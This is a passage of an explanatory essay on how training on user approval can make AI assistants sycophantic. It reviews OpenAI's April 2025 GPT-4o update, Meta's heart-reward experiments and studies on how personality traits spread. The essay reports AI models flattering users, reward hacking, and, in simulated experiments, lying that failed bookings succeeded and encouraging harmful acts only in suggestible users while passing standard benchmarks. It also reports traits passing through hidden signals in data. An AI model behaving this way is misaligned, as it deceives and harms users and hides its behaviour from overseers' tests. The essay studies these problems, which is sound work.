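The three collections used different judges and gave them different tasks. HH-RLHF's crowdworkers judged answers as if they had written the requests themselves, while Chatbot Arena's voters judged answers to requests they had written. Community Alignment set out to record differences in values, which may have encouraged annotators to consider what a good answer would be rather than which one pleased them.

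As the stakes of the conversation rose from low to high, the gap in favor of agreeable answers fell from 12.5 to 2.9 points in HH-RLHF but rose from 7.8 to 16.3 in Chatbot Arena. This may be because paid workers become more careful when they imagine a serious problem, while people who actually have the problem want reassurance. The data can't confirm this, because the collections also differ in their topics and in the models that wrote the answers. Community Alignment, for example, has far more claims about people's views of themselves, and Chatbot Arena has more users who seem unwilling to hear criticism.

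The gap also varied with users' attitudes. When the user was right but seemed defensive or had already settled on a view, it reached 21.8 points in Chatbot Arena and 19.3 in HH-RLHF. When Chatbot Arena users made an invalid claim but invited criticism, the gap was −3.5, which could be chance but is far below the +23.4 for invalid moral claims. This suggests that users who invite criticism may well want it.

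Language does not seem to explain why Community Alignment differs from the others, since its English-language portion has a gap of just 0.7 points. Its U.S. annotators still favored the more agreeable answer by 10.1 points when the user's factual claim was invalid, but they disfavored it by 14.2 points when the user made a contested claim about themselves.

Chatbot Arena is the most relevant of the three to the suspected loop because its voters judge their own conversations, as ChatGPT users do when they choose between two answers. Its voters also most favored agreement with invalid moral claims. The audit therefore weakens the claim that human feedback in general teaches flattery more than the claim that users' own votes do. But Chatbot Arena's voters are volunteers on a site for comparing models, and many may be testing the models rather than seeking advice. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic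 has released a comparable audit of the ratings inside its own product. The closest is OpenAI's statement, which Lee summarizes, that user feedback can lean toward more agreeable answers.

### The complaints of April and the protests of August

Users' public behavior in 2025 seems to be mixed evidence on whether people prefer agreeable answers. In April, people shared screenshots of ChatGPT applauding foolish and sometimes dangerous ideas, although users in OpenAI's tests had liked the update that caused this.

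These reactions are compatible because a tester sees only a few answers, each of which may be pleasant, while a daily user notices that the assistant praises everything they write. Flattery may also work best when it passes for a fair assessment, as it did for the participants who called an affirming chatbot objective. In their preprint, Cheng and colleagues suggest that people's preferences may shift once the flattery becomes visible, though they did not test this.

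Some users recognize flattery and enjoy it anyway, including the one quoted in the title of Caddy's (2026) *'I find it sycophantic, but it gives me dopamine hits'*. Caddy, a technology journalist, dislikes the constant praise and set out to understand users who love it. A few interviews can't establish how common such users are, but they show that teaching people to spot flattery won't necessarily make them vote against it.

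In August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's model menu. OpenAI had trained the new model to flatter less, and reported that sycophantic replies had fallen from 14.5% to under 6% on prompts designed to provoke them. Many users protested that the new model was cold and asked for the old one back. Within days, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers.

Some of the users who protested probably wanted flattery. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in an interview that month that some people had asked for the more flattering behavior back because nobody in their lives had ever encouraged them. Others missed GPT-4o's style in creative writing, had built their routines around it, or objected to losing a familiar tool without notice. GPT-5 also had technical problems on its first day that made it seem less capable than it was. People who preferred the new model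 had no reason to campaign, so we can't infer from the protest what most users wanted.

OpenAI's figures from the following January suggest that the committed group was small. When the company announced that it would retire GPT-4o for good, it said 0.1% of ChatGPT's users still chose the model each day. That is still several hundred thousand people, and the figure somewhat understates demand because only paying customers could select the model.

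About a week after releasing GPT-5, OpenAI made it warmer for everyone in response to complaints that it was too formal, and said that internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy. Users' expressed preferences therefore changed the shared default, though through public complaints rather than a reward model. If OpenAI's tests were sound, the model became warmer, as users had asked, without becoming more sycophantic.

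### Do people want warmth or agreement?

Cheng and colleagues came closest to separating the effects of tone and verdict. In their first experiment with imagined quarrels, they varied both. Some participants read a reply in the voice of a close friend, and others read one with the same content in a more neutral style. The verdict affected how participants rated the reply and whether they would return, but the friendly tone had no clear effect of its own on either. The researchers found that tone changed the verdict's influence on only one measure, moral trust.

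This result suggests that people reward agreement, so companies may not be able to satisfy users by delivering honest content in a kind voice. But the neutral replies kept GPT-4o's usual style, which was already polite, so the experiment compared ordinary politeness with extra friendliness. Participants also read only one reply, about someone else's quarrel. The users who protested in August had months of conversations behind them, and tone may matter much more over that time.

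Nobody appears to have published the equivalent measurement for personality presets. OpenAI has not released a full breakdown of how many users choose each one, and neither Cheng and colleagues nor Hall and Hart let participants pick a chatbot's personality. Even a complete count would not show why people chose each preset. Some people may select Friendly to make criticism easier to take, and others because they expect less of it. Someone who selects Candid may want blunt corrections or may just dislike an effusive tone.

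OpenAI could learn more by showing users of each preset a warm answer and a plain answer to the same flawed plan. In the first test, both answers would point out the flaw, and in the second, both would miss it. If Friendly users chose the warm answer in both tests but still gave higher ratings to the answers that pointed out the flaw, the company could safely treat their choice of preset as a request about tone.

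## What happens when a model is trained on users' approval?

Training on users' approval can turn a slight preference into a strong habit. It probably helped make ChatGPT more sycophantic in April 2025, and that episode is the best real-world evidence for link 3, in which trained behavior reaches the model that everyone shares. But no published experiment isolates the effect of real users' ratings on sycophancy, and models also learn from other sources to agree with people.

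### Why a slight preference can become a habit

The penalty for drifting from the starting model, mentioned earlier, can be written exactly. Training maximizes the average reward minus β times the drift, where β (beta) is a number the developer sets. To measure drift, the developer takes the logarithm of each answer's new probability divided by its old one, and averages this over the new model's answers. The best attainable model then follows a simple rule:

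new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward/β)

The symbol ∝ means that we still have to rescale the results so that the probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1.

We can derive the rule by shifting a little probability from answer B to answer A. The average reward changes in proportion to r_A − r_B, and the penalty changes in proportion to β times the difference between log(new/old) for A and log(new/old) for B. At the optimum these two changes must cancel, or a further shift would improve the total. So training multiplies the odds of A against B by e^((r_A − r_B)/β). *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives the full proof. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), physicists already knew the rule as the Boltzmann distribution, and researchers working on language models largely rediscovered it.

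Now suppose that agreeable answers win 55% of comparisons against answers that correct the user. Under the usual formula for reward models, their reward is then 0.20 higher. If the model currently gives the agreeable answer 30% of the time, training with β = 0.1 multiplies the odds of an agreeable answer by about 7.4 and raises its share to about 76%. With β = 1, training multiplies the odds by only 1.22, and the share rises to about 34%.

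The voters in this invented example are close to indifferent, and they are the same voters in both cases. What separates 76% from 34% is β, which the developer may have chosen for reasons that have nothing to do with flattery. (The value of β means little by itself, since doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β.)

The result also depends on how often the old model gave the agreeable answer. If it did so 1% of the time, training with β = 0.1 raises that to only 7%. An answer with zero probability would stay at zero, but language models give almost any text some tiny probability, and a large enough reward can make a very rare answer common.

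Many developers now skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, a method called Direct Preference Optimization. This doesn't avoid the problem, because the method rests on the same rule, with the reward left implicit, as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains.

### When flattery earns the higher reward

The example gave every agreeable answer the same lead, but in practice some agreeable answers get high rewards and others get low ones. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyzed how this affects a model's answers to users who hold a false belief. Under gentle training, the model becomes more likely to endorse the belief if endorsing answers get a higher average reward than correcting ones. Under hard training, the average matters less and the highest rewards matter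 more, because exp(reward/β) grows so steeply. A few endorsing answers with exceptionally high rewards can then make the model more sycophantic, even if correcting answers get a higher average reward.

Winning most of the votes doesn't guarantee a higher average reward. Suppose that in nine comparisons out of ten the user's mistake is subtle, and the answer endorsing it gets 57% of the votes. In the tenth the mistake is glaring, and the endorsing answer gets only 2%. Endorsing answers have won 51.5% of all the votes, but their average reward is about 0.14 lower than that of the competing answers, because the one large loss outweighs the nine small wins. People who reliably vote against blatant flattery can therefore protect a model to some extent, even if they usually fall for the subtle kind.

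To find out how often real reward models reward flattery, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added a wrong guess from the user, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each question, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the guess and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. The endorsing answers had a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. Since corrections scored higher on most prompts, training on these rewards probably wouldn't make a model agree with everything.

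The researchers then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of candidates grew, sycophancy rose on prompts where the reward favored endorsement and fell on the others. This is decent evidence that the mechanism works as the mathematics predicts, at least for factual questions with a planted mistake. But public reward models aren't the ones OpenAI or Anthropic uses, so the 30% to 40% figure may not apply to ChatGPT or Claude.

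Shapira and colleagues also conjecture, but did not test, that the bias is worse when the person who wrote the prompt judges the answers. A judge who shares the user's misconception will tend to prefer the answer that repeats it, and the user is the judge most likely to hold that misconception. If the conjecture is right, thumbs ratings are especially prone to the bias, since they always come from the person who wrote the prompt.

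### The update of April 2025

OpenAI often updates the model behind ChatGPT without renaming it. In the year after GPT-4o's launch in May 2024, the company released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness. For each update, engineers test many small training changes separately, then combine the promising ones. The April 2025 update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent information, each of which had looked beneficial on its own.

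One of the changes added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to OpenAI, the changes together weakened the influence of its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A small change in the weights given to different rewards can reverse the direction of training. Suppose that the primary reward scores a needed correction 0.2 points above flattery, while the thumbs reward scores flattery 0.5 points above the correction. If the primary reward has 80% of the weight, the correction leads by 0.06. With β = 0.1, a model that flattered 30% of the time would end up doing so 19% of the time. If the primary reward has only 60% of the weight, flattery leads by 0.08, and the same model would end up flattering 49% of the time. These numbers are only illustrative, because OpenAI has not published its weights.

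OpenAI's standard evaluations before release showed no serious problem, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process. It gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' unease and released the update.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for their *New York Times* investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. Engineers had created many versions of the update and tested a handful on users. The standout was known internally as HH. Four employees said that users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it daily. The return rate had become an important measure for the team in charge of ChatGPT, so Ruth, the baker with the flawed budget, could have counted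 in HH's favor just by opening the app the next morning.

Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, then gave HH what the company calls a "vibe check". A member of the team said they found it too eager to keep the conversation going and to validate the user in over-the-top language. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, while three employees told the *Times* that Model Behavior had set up a chat channel to discuss it. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never entered the formal test results, but the employees describe a much clearer warning than OpenAI does.

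OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Users soon complained that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses. One jokingly asked whether a café serving soggy cereal was a good business idea, and ChatGPT said it had potential. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the instructions it puts before every conversation, which reduced the flattery without retraining. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

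That earlier version, called GG, dated from late March. Sam Altman had complained publicly that "the last couple of" updates had made the model too sycophantic, and according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, this included GG. OpenAI kept it anyway because it was better at mathematics, science and coding than its predecessors. Withdrawing the new reward therefore did not rid ChatGPT of sycophancy. The thumbs ratings could still have been the main cause. OpenAI's first statement on the episode described them as a regular part of how it trains its models, so GG may have learned from them too, by some means other than the new reward.

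The accounts also differ on the cause. The *Times* reports that OpenAI's teams examined HH and traced the problem to giving too much weight to exchanges users liked. OpenAI was more cautious. In what it called an early assessment, it said that each of the changes may have contributed, that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift, and that memory can make sycophancy worse in some cases. Neither account mentions the obvious experiment of training the same update again without the thumbs reward and comparing the two models.

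I would expect the truth to be closer to OpenAI's version, because a company rarely changes just one thing between updates.

Whatever the exact mix, the episode involved two of the three routes. The reward route probably made HH more flattering, and the release route then gave HH an advantage over the other candidates. Ratings and return visits come from the same people, so the second check was likely to repeat the first check's error.

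OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests to its release process, but it still faces commercial pressure. In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the newer, safer model wasn't connecting with users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that a linked memo set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. Such a goal gives a company a reason to prefer whichever candidate model brings people back, even though the goal isn't itself a training reward.

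### Meta's experiment with hearts

Meta has published an experiment that the GPT-4o case lacks, comparing models that differ only in how much weight their training gave to users' approval. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, measured approval by the heart emoji that people can attach to a reply from the Meta AI chatbot. Hearts appear on only about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages. The researchers chose them partly because people who gave more hearts on their first day were somewhat more likely to still be using the chatbot in their second week. Thumbs-up ratings were also linked to continued use, but more weakly.

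The researchers collected a million examples, making sure that 10% had hearts, and trained a reward model to predict whether a reply would get one. It scored a reply with a heart above a reply without one about 85% of the time. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score also had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts that Meta saw in live tests. The researchers suggest using it alongside other checks to screen new models before release. A company that did so could let users' past approval influence a release without asking any current user to vote.

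Meta then trained three versions of a Llama 3 model. For each prompt, the model wrote four answers and learned from the one with the highest score. Reward models trained on expert annotators' judgments scored helpfulness and safety, which counted for 0.7 and 0.3 in all three versions. Only the weight on hearts varied. Meta then tested each version on at least a million prompts from real users.

| Version | Weight on hearts | Hearts in live test | Helpfulness score | Safety violations | Replies with "bye" |
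|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | n/a | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

Hearts are rare, so the gains are small in absolute terms. The aggressive version got about 128 hearts per 100,000 messages, compared with 100 for the baseline. The moderate version's gain is only just statistically significant. Han and colleagues describe the losses in helpfulness as 4% and 16%, but these percentages mean little because a reward model's scores have no natural zero. Helpfulness scores did fall further as the weight on hearts rose. Safety got slightly worse in both versions, with no sign that a larger weight did more damage.

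The replies became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks, and stayed about the same length. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The models also learned to say goodbye, because people in the training data often used a heart to end a pleasant conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The aggressive version began to close conversations for no reason, and in one example it said "Bye!" turn after turn to someone typing gibberish. Researchers call this reward hacking, which here meant producing more of a feature that was associated with approval.

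Both heart-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, but HH was too eager to keep people talking. The difference may come from the signals, since users tend to give a heart at the end of a chat, while daily return rewards a model for giving them a reason to come back. Users' approval therefore shouldn't be treated as a single signal that pushes every model in the same direction.

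The paper doesn't report a test of whether Meta's training made the model more sycophantic. It measured tone with a sentiment classifier, but a cheerful reply can still correct the user. There are reasons to worry, because the researchers found that the reward model was poor at telling factual replies from non-factual ones and sometimes penalized the chatbot for properly refusing a request. A reward that favors encouragement and can't recognize a falsehood gives the chatbot no incentive to say "your first-week figure looks too hopeful" rather than "what a brilliant plan". Meta could find out whether the training increased sycophancy by giving all three versions of the model the same sycophancy test, since they already differ in the relevant respect.

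### Models that single out suggestible users

An average over a million prompts can hide serious harm to a few people. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied this problem in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, using simulated users played mostly by a small language model. In each round, the simulated users talked to the newest version of a chatbot and gave some conversations a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the researchers then trained the chatbot on those ratings. This is closer to a running feedback loop than anything Meta or OpenAI has described, except that the simulated users' tastes never changed.

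The researchers started with a version of Llama 3 that its developer had trained to behave safely, and tested it in four kinds of situation. In the first, users were tempted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and approved of encouragement. In the second, users were undecided about a risky act. In the third, they asked political questions that revealed their opinions. In the fourth, they wanted to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed and they couldn't see that it had.

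Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds of training. The chatbot encouraged drug use and violence, endorsed political views no matter how extreme, and told users that failed bookings had gone through. The simulated users were designed to be easy to exploit, so the results don't show how often real people would reward such replies.

More worryingly, when only 2% of the users in the therapy-like conversations were exploitable, the model learned to encourage harmful behavior in those users while still giving everyone else sensible advice. The exploitable users' background descriptions hinted that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Williams and colleagues report that the effect didn't depend on the hint about gullibility, so other differences between the two groups could serve as the cue.

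The sensible 98% of users offered no protection because the reward rule applies separately to each context, so their ratings mainly affect how the model behaves in conversations like their own. A model that can distinguish the two kinds of user can earn approval from both. Saved memories and written instructions provide many clues to which kind it is talking to, and a personality preset might too, though the experiment didn't include any.

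Ordinary tests would probably miss a model like this. In many cases the trained models scored about the same as the original on standard sycophancy benchmarks, and when 2% of users were exploitable, there was no difference. Adding safety examples to the training data did little to stop the harmful behavior, even when they made up 75% of the data, though it improved the benchmark scores. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations before training worked better in some settings, but in the booking task the chatbot stopped lying about the ticket and learned to talk people out of the trip instead.

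These results come from small models that are now two years old, and no real people were involved. They show that approval training can produce targeted manipulation when some users reward it. Whether enough real users reward it is a separate question, and Anthropic has the most relevant data on it.

### How Claude's users rated troubling conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations in which Claude might leave people less able to run their own lives. The researchers used Claude models to classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, without reading them individually. They checked for three risks: Claude might distort a user's picture of reality, make moral judgments in the user's place, or take over personal decisions. They call this "disempowerment potential" because a transcript rarely shows what happened afterward.

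Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorting the user's view of reality, occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The distortion most often arose when Claude validated what the user already believed, sometimes with words like "CONFIRMED", and the user built on that. Outright invention was seldom the cause. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software.

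The researchers examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. For all three kinds of risk, conversations with a moderate or severe risk got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. A company that trained a model on these ratings without correcting for this would reward some of the conversations it should worry about most.

Conversations in which people had acted on Claude's advice and regretted it got far fewer thumbs-up ratings than average. But when people seemed to have adopted a false belief, ratings were above average, presumably because they still believed it. Training on approval can therefore reduce mistakes that users discover during the conversation, but it does little to reduce other mistakes.

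These comparisons don't prove that users liked the harmful part. A rating covers the whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a more careful reply. People who bring personal troubles to Claude may also be more grateful than people trying to fix broken code, although the researchers say the pattern was consistent across topics.

Sharma and colleagues checked whether this bias had reached a reward model of the kind used to train Claude. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite risky replies, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 answers to each, and used a standard Anthropic reward model to pick the best from increasingly large sets. The share of risky replies among those picked barely changed as the sets grew. This reward model was designed to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers rather than popular ones, which may be why it lacked the strong bias in users'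 ratings. But training a model with it would probably leave risky replies about as common as before.

In the rated conversations, moderate and severe risks became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025. An escalating loop would produce that pattern, but so would a change in who leaves ratings. As models make fewer basic errors, fewer people press thumbs-down over broken code, so personal conversations make up a larger share of the rated ones. The researchers could not separate these explanations, and they caution against blaming any particular model.

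### Agreement without users' ratings

A model could learn to flatter users even if its developer ignored every thumbs-up. Developers increasingly use a language model instead of people to judge answers against written criteria. Bhattacharjee and colleagues, who found only a weak bias toward agreement in their audit of preference data, also tested which answers these models rate highly.

The researchers chose 20 desirable traits, such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony, and asked Claude Opus to write grading criteria for each, without mentioning sycophancy. They also wrote criteria that favored the opposite of each trait. Then they trained copies of a small Llama model, one for each set of criteria, on about 31,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena and HH-RLHF. People had written the prompts, but the rewards came entirely from the judge.

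After 1,000 training steps, models whose judges valued the traits agreed inappropriately with 39.9% of test messages on average, compared with 36.9% for models trained under the opposite instructions. The gap was in the same direction for all 20 traits and largest for supportiveness, at 6 percentage points. The average gap had grown steadily from 0.3 points at step 10 to 1.7 at step 500, so longer training might have widened it further.

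Some of the criteria came close to rewarding sycophancy explicitly. Those for social harmony, for example, favored answers that avoid "contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers had also picked the 20 traits from about 3,600 because they expected these to favor sycophancy. When they chose 20 traits at random, some increased sycophancy and others reduced it. The experiment shows that a well-meant instruction can reward flattery by accident, but not that this is common in commercial training. A company that wants its assistant to be supportive should check how the judge interprets "supportive".

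In a third group, models trained with a neutral judge still agreed inappropriately 37.9% of the time. This result deserves more attention than the 3-point gap because most of the sycophancy was present without any instruction to be supportive, which suggests that the model had picked it up earlier.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) makes that case directly. It examined copies of three families of open models, SmolLM3, OLMo and Tülu, saved at each stage of training. It concludes that sycophancy arises mainly in pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, with preference training playing a secondary role. This is plausible, since people often agree with each other online, and a model that predicts text well will learn to follow an opinion with agreement. But these models are a poor test of what thumbs ratings do, because their developers didn't have millions of ChatGPT users' ratings to train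 on.

Researchers disagree about when in training sycophancy begins. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) lists conflicting results. One group found that small base models abandon a correct answer about half the time when someone merely challenges it. Another concluded that base models "barely cave" and that later training makes them easy to sway. A pseudonymous researcher tested OpenAI's base models in 2023 and found them hardly sycophantic. Some of the conflict may come from the tests, because echoing a user's political opinion and giving up a correct answer under pressure are different behaviors, and because a base model has no settled role as an assistant.

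A model's tendency to flatter can begin in pretraining and then be amplified by users' ratings, so both affect how much it flatters. In the example with β = 0.1, the agreeable share reached 76% because the model already gave agreeable answers 30% of the time. If pretraining had left that share at 5%, the same votes would have raised it to only 28%.

Users' ratings may contribute to sycophancy even when it first appears during supervised fine-tuning. If a company chose example answers that users had liked, a researcher comparing saved copies of the model would see sycophancy rise sharply before preference training began.

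## Does training for one personality affect users who did not choose it?

Training for one personality can affect users who did not choose it. OpenAI has documented one harmless case, in which a reward meant for a single ChatGPT preset changed how the model wrote for everyone. In small open models, agreement also spreads beyond the conditions in which researchers trained it, sometimes more easily than a verbal habit does. But nobody seems to have run the most direct test of link 3, which would be to train a model to be warm only under a Friendly preset and then check how often it flatters users who never selected that preset.

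### The goblins in ChatGPT

After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. The company began checking its responses for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include them in the check. According to OpenAI's April 2026 account, the company found that the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen 175% since the launch, and the use of "gremlin" 52%. It was not especially alarmed at the time.

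GPT-5.4 used the words even more, and this time OpenAI checked which users were getting them. The "Nerdy" preset accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, so the average Nerdy response had about 78 times as many mentions as the average response without the preset. The preset's message asks for playful language, which explains some of this, though the parts OpenAI published don't mention creatures.

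OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers the model had written during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with its answers to the same tasks that didn't. The reward for Nerdy style scored the answers with those words higher in 76.2% of the audited datasets.

The company also tracked how often the words appeared during training, with and without the preset's message. Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases. If Nerdy responses went from one goblin per 100 responses to three, other responses would have gone from about one per 7,800 to three per 7,800, an increase most people without the preset would not have noticed. These starting rates are invented, but the ratio between them matches OpenAI's figures.

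OpenAI retired Nerdy in mid-March 2026, and goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 fell. By then GPT-5.5 was already in training. OpenAI searched that model's fine-tuning examples and found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, along with other tics involving raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy preset, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did without the preset. OpenAI instructed Codex to avoid mentioning creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant", as quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*.

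### Why the reward didn't stay with the preset

All of ChatGPT's presets can run on one set of weights. Training that makes the Nerdy preset more likely to use "goblin" in a metaphor has to change some of those weights, and many of them are also used to generate metaphors for users who did not choose Nerdy.

Suppose, as a toy model, that the log odds of a creature word are a + b when the preset's message is present and a when it isn't. Raising a increases the Nerdy reward as much as raising b by the same amount, so training raises both equally, and the log odds rise half as much without the preset as with it. The reward can't penalize this increase outside the preset, because it only scores Nerdy answers.

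Adding a fixed amount to a rare word's log odds multiplies its frequency by nearly the same factor, whatever its starting frequency. OpenAI found near-equal relative increases, which is what we would expect if almost all of the change had gone into a, the shared part. Mentions of goblins could still be concentrated among Nerdy users, because b was probably large to begin with.

Training on the model's own answers can spread the habit further. According to OpenAI, some of the answers the model wrote during reinforcement learning, which by then used more creature words, became examples for supervised fine-tuning. OpenAI doesn't specify whether it kept the preset's message attached to them.

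The account doesn't show how much of GPT-5.5's habit came from reused text. GPT-5.5 began training before OpenAI found the cause, so the Nerdy reward may also have affected it directly. To separate the two effects, OpenAI would have had to train a copy of the model without the goblin examples, and it reports no such experiment.

The reward came from OpenAI, not from users' choices, so the case is good evidence for link 3 but no evidence for links 1 or 2. It also concerns a word that anyone can count. Flattery has no such marker, so a similar spread of it would be much harder to notice.

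### Does agreement spread as easily as goblins?

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied the goblin case directly in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*. They fine-tuned two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, to mention goblins, attaching the same prompt to every training example. They repeated this with 15 different prompts and three other behaviors, then tested each model under prompts it had not been trained with.

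One of the other behaviors was sycophancy. In every training example, a user proposes the correct greatest common divisor of two numbers, and the model confirms the answer with praise. The researchers then measured how often the model confirmed the user's answer when it was wrong.

The table gives average results for three of the prompts. In the first row, the model trained only under one of these prompts. In the second, it trained only under its default, with no added prompt. In the third, it trained under the default first, then under one of the prompts.

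| Training | Goblins, same prompt | Goblins, other prompts | Wrong answers confirmed, same prompt | Wrong answers confirmed, other prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added prompt only | 63.8% | 0.4% | 67.1% | 46.1% |
| Default only | 40.2% | 46.4% | 60.5% | 52.3% |
| Default, then added prompt | 72.8% | 68.0% | 77.5% | 70.8% |

When the model was trained only under an added prompt, the goblin habit barely spread to other prompts, while sycophancy spread widely. Some of that 46% may have been there before training, because the comparison doesn't include an untrained model. Still, agreement seems harder to confine than a verbal habit. Every user in the training examples deserved the confirmation, so the examples contained no flattery in the strict sense. The model seems to have learned to confirm and praise without first checking whether the user is right.

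One of the 15 prompts was the opening line of OpenAI's Nerdy message. The goblin habit again did not spread beyond the prompt it was trained under, which appears to contradict what happened at OpenAI. The third row suggests a possible explanation. In a model that had already learned the habit under its default, further training under an added prompt raised goblin mentions elsewhere from 46.4% to 68.0%. ChatGPT's model goes through much of its training without any preset, so a habit may have more ways to spread beyond the preset than it had in a fresh copy of Qwen. OpenAI also used reinforcement learning, while Zhao and colleagues taught the habit by imitation.

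The trained behavior also tended to spread more widely when the training prompt was closer to the default. The researchers measured closeness by comparing the model's internal activity under each prompt with its activity under the default. The average correlation between closeness and spread was 0.72 in Qwen and 0.59 in Llama. After training under "You are a helpful assistant", Qwen mentioned goblins in 56% of answers under that prompt and 39% under others. A Friendly or Professional preset is probably closer to the ordinary assistant than a nerdy mentor is, so the effects of training for it may well spread more, though nobody has tested this on ChatGPT's presets.

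Sycophancy also spreads easily between topics. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained five open models to give sycophantic answers to legal or medical questions, then tested them on other subjects such as finance, security and sports. The models gave sycophantic answers on the new subjects about as often as on the ones they were trained on.

In the same experiments, unsafe advice spread less when the researchers trained only the model's last few layers (layers are the successive stages through which a model processes text), but the choice of layers made almost no difference for sycophancy. Mukherjee and colleagues suspect that sycophancy generalizes so easily that new topics hardly count as new. Their experiments didn't vary the prompt, so they are evidence about whether flattery about Ruth's budget would extend to her health questions,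 but not about whether it would reach her neighbor who uses the Default style.

### Training for a warmer tone

A company that trains for a Friendly preset presumably wants a warmer tone without making the model more likely to agree with users. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested whether this is possible in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They took 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite the 3,667 replies in a warmer style, with instructions to keep the meaning and facts. They then fine-tuned five models on the rewritten conversations: two sizes of Llama, a Mistral, a Qwen and GPT-4o.

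They compared each model with its original on trivia, medical exam questions, questions that invite common falsehoods, and prompts about conspiracy theories. The originals got between 4% and 35% wrong, depending on the task. The warm versions got 8.6 percentage points more wrong on medicine, 8.4 on common falsehoods, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The average increase was 7.4 points. (The abstract speaks of 10 to 30 points, which is well above this average.)

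When the user also stated a wrong belief, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London", the accuracy gap between the warm and original models grew to 11 points. When the user instead mentioned being sad, the gap was 11.9 points. It shrank to 5.2 when the user expressed admiration for the model, which suggests that the warm models did not simply defer to anyone friendly. Most of the loss in accuracy occurred even when the user stated no belief, so warmth training seems to have made the models less accurate in general as well as more sycophantic.

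This study has strong controls. Any fine-tuning can degrade a model, so the researchers also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. Those models did about as well as the originals or better. The warm models scored about the same as before on standard tests of knowledge and arithmetic, except for the smallest Llama, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. The warm models also refused harmful requests as often as before. Their answers were shorter, but adjusting for length still left an average effect of 7.0 points.

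A weakness is that GPT-4o wrote the warm replies, and the researchers checked only 50 of them. If the rewriting sometimes made corrections vague, the models would have learned to be vague too. Ibrahim and colleagues also caution that commercial training is more sophisticated than theirs, and they don't claim that every way of adding warmth has this drawback. OpenAI reported that it made GPT-5 warmer without increasing sycophancy, which also suggests that the drawback may be avoidable.

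Prompting three of the models with the warmth instructions, without training them, produced smaller and less consistent losses, though Qwen's still reached 14 points when the user stated a wrong belief. The study did not attach a preset to its training examples, so it shows what happens when a company makes its default warmer. Whether training under a Friendly preset would affect other users in the same way depends on the kind of spread that Zhao and colleagues measured.

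### Traits hidden in ordinary text

The goblins left a visible trace in GPT-5.5's training examples, but other traits may not. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2026), the researchers told a "teacher" model that it loved owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a number and fine-tuned a "student" copy of the same model on the rest. The student named the owl as its favorite animal 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterward. Researchers call this effect subliminal learning.

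The teacher model's preference for owls came only from an instruction, and a preset's personality can too. If a company trains its next model on text generated with such a preset, deleting every "goblin" or "brilliant" from that text might not keep the personality out of the new model.

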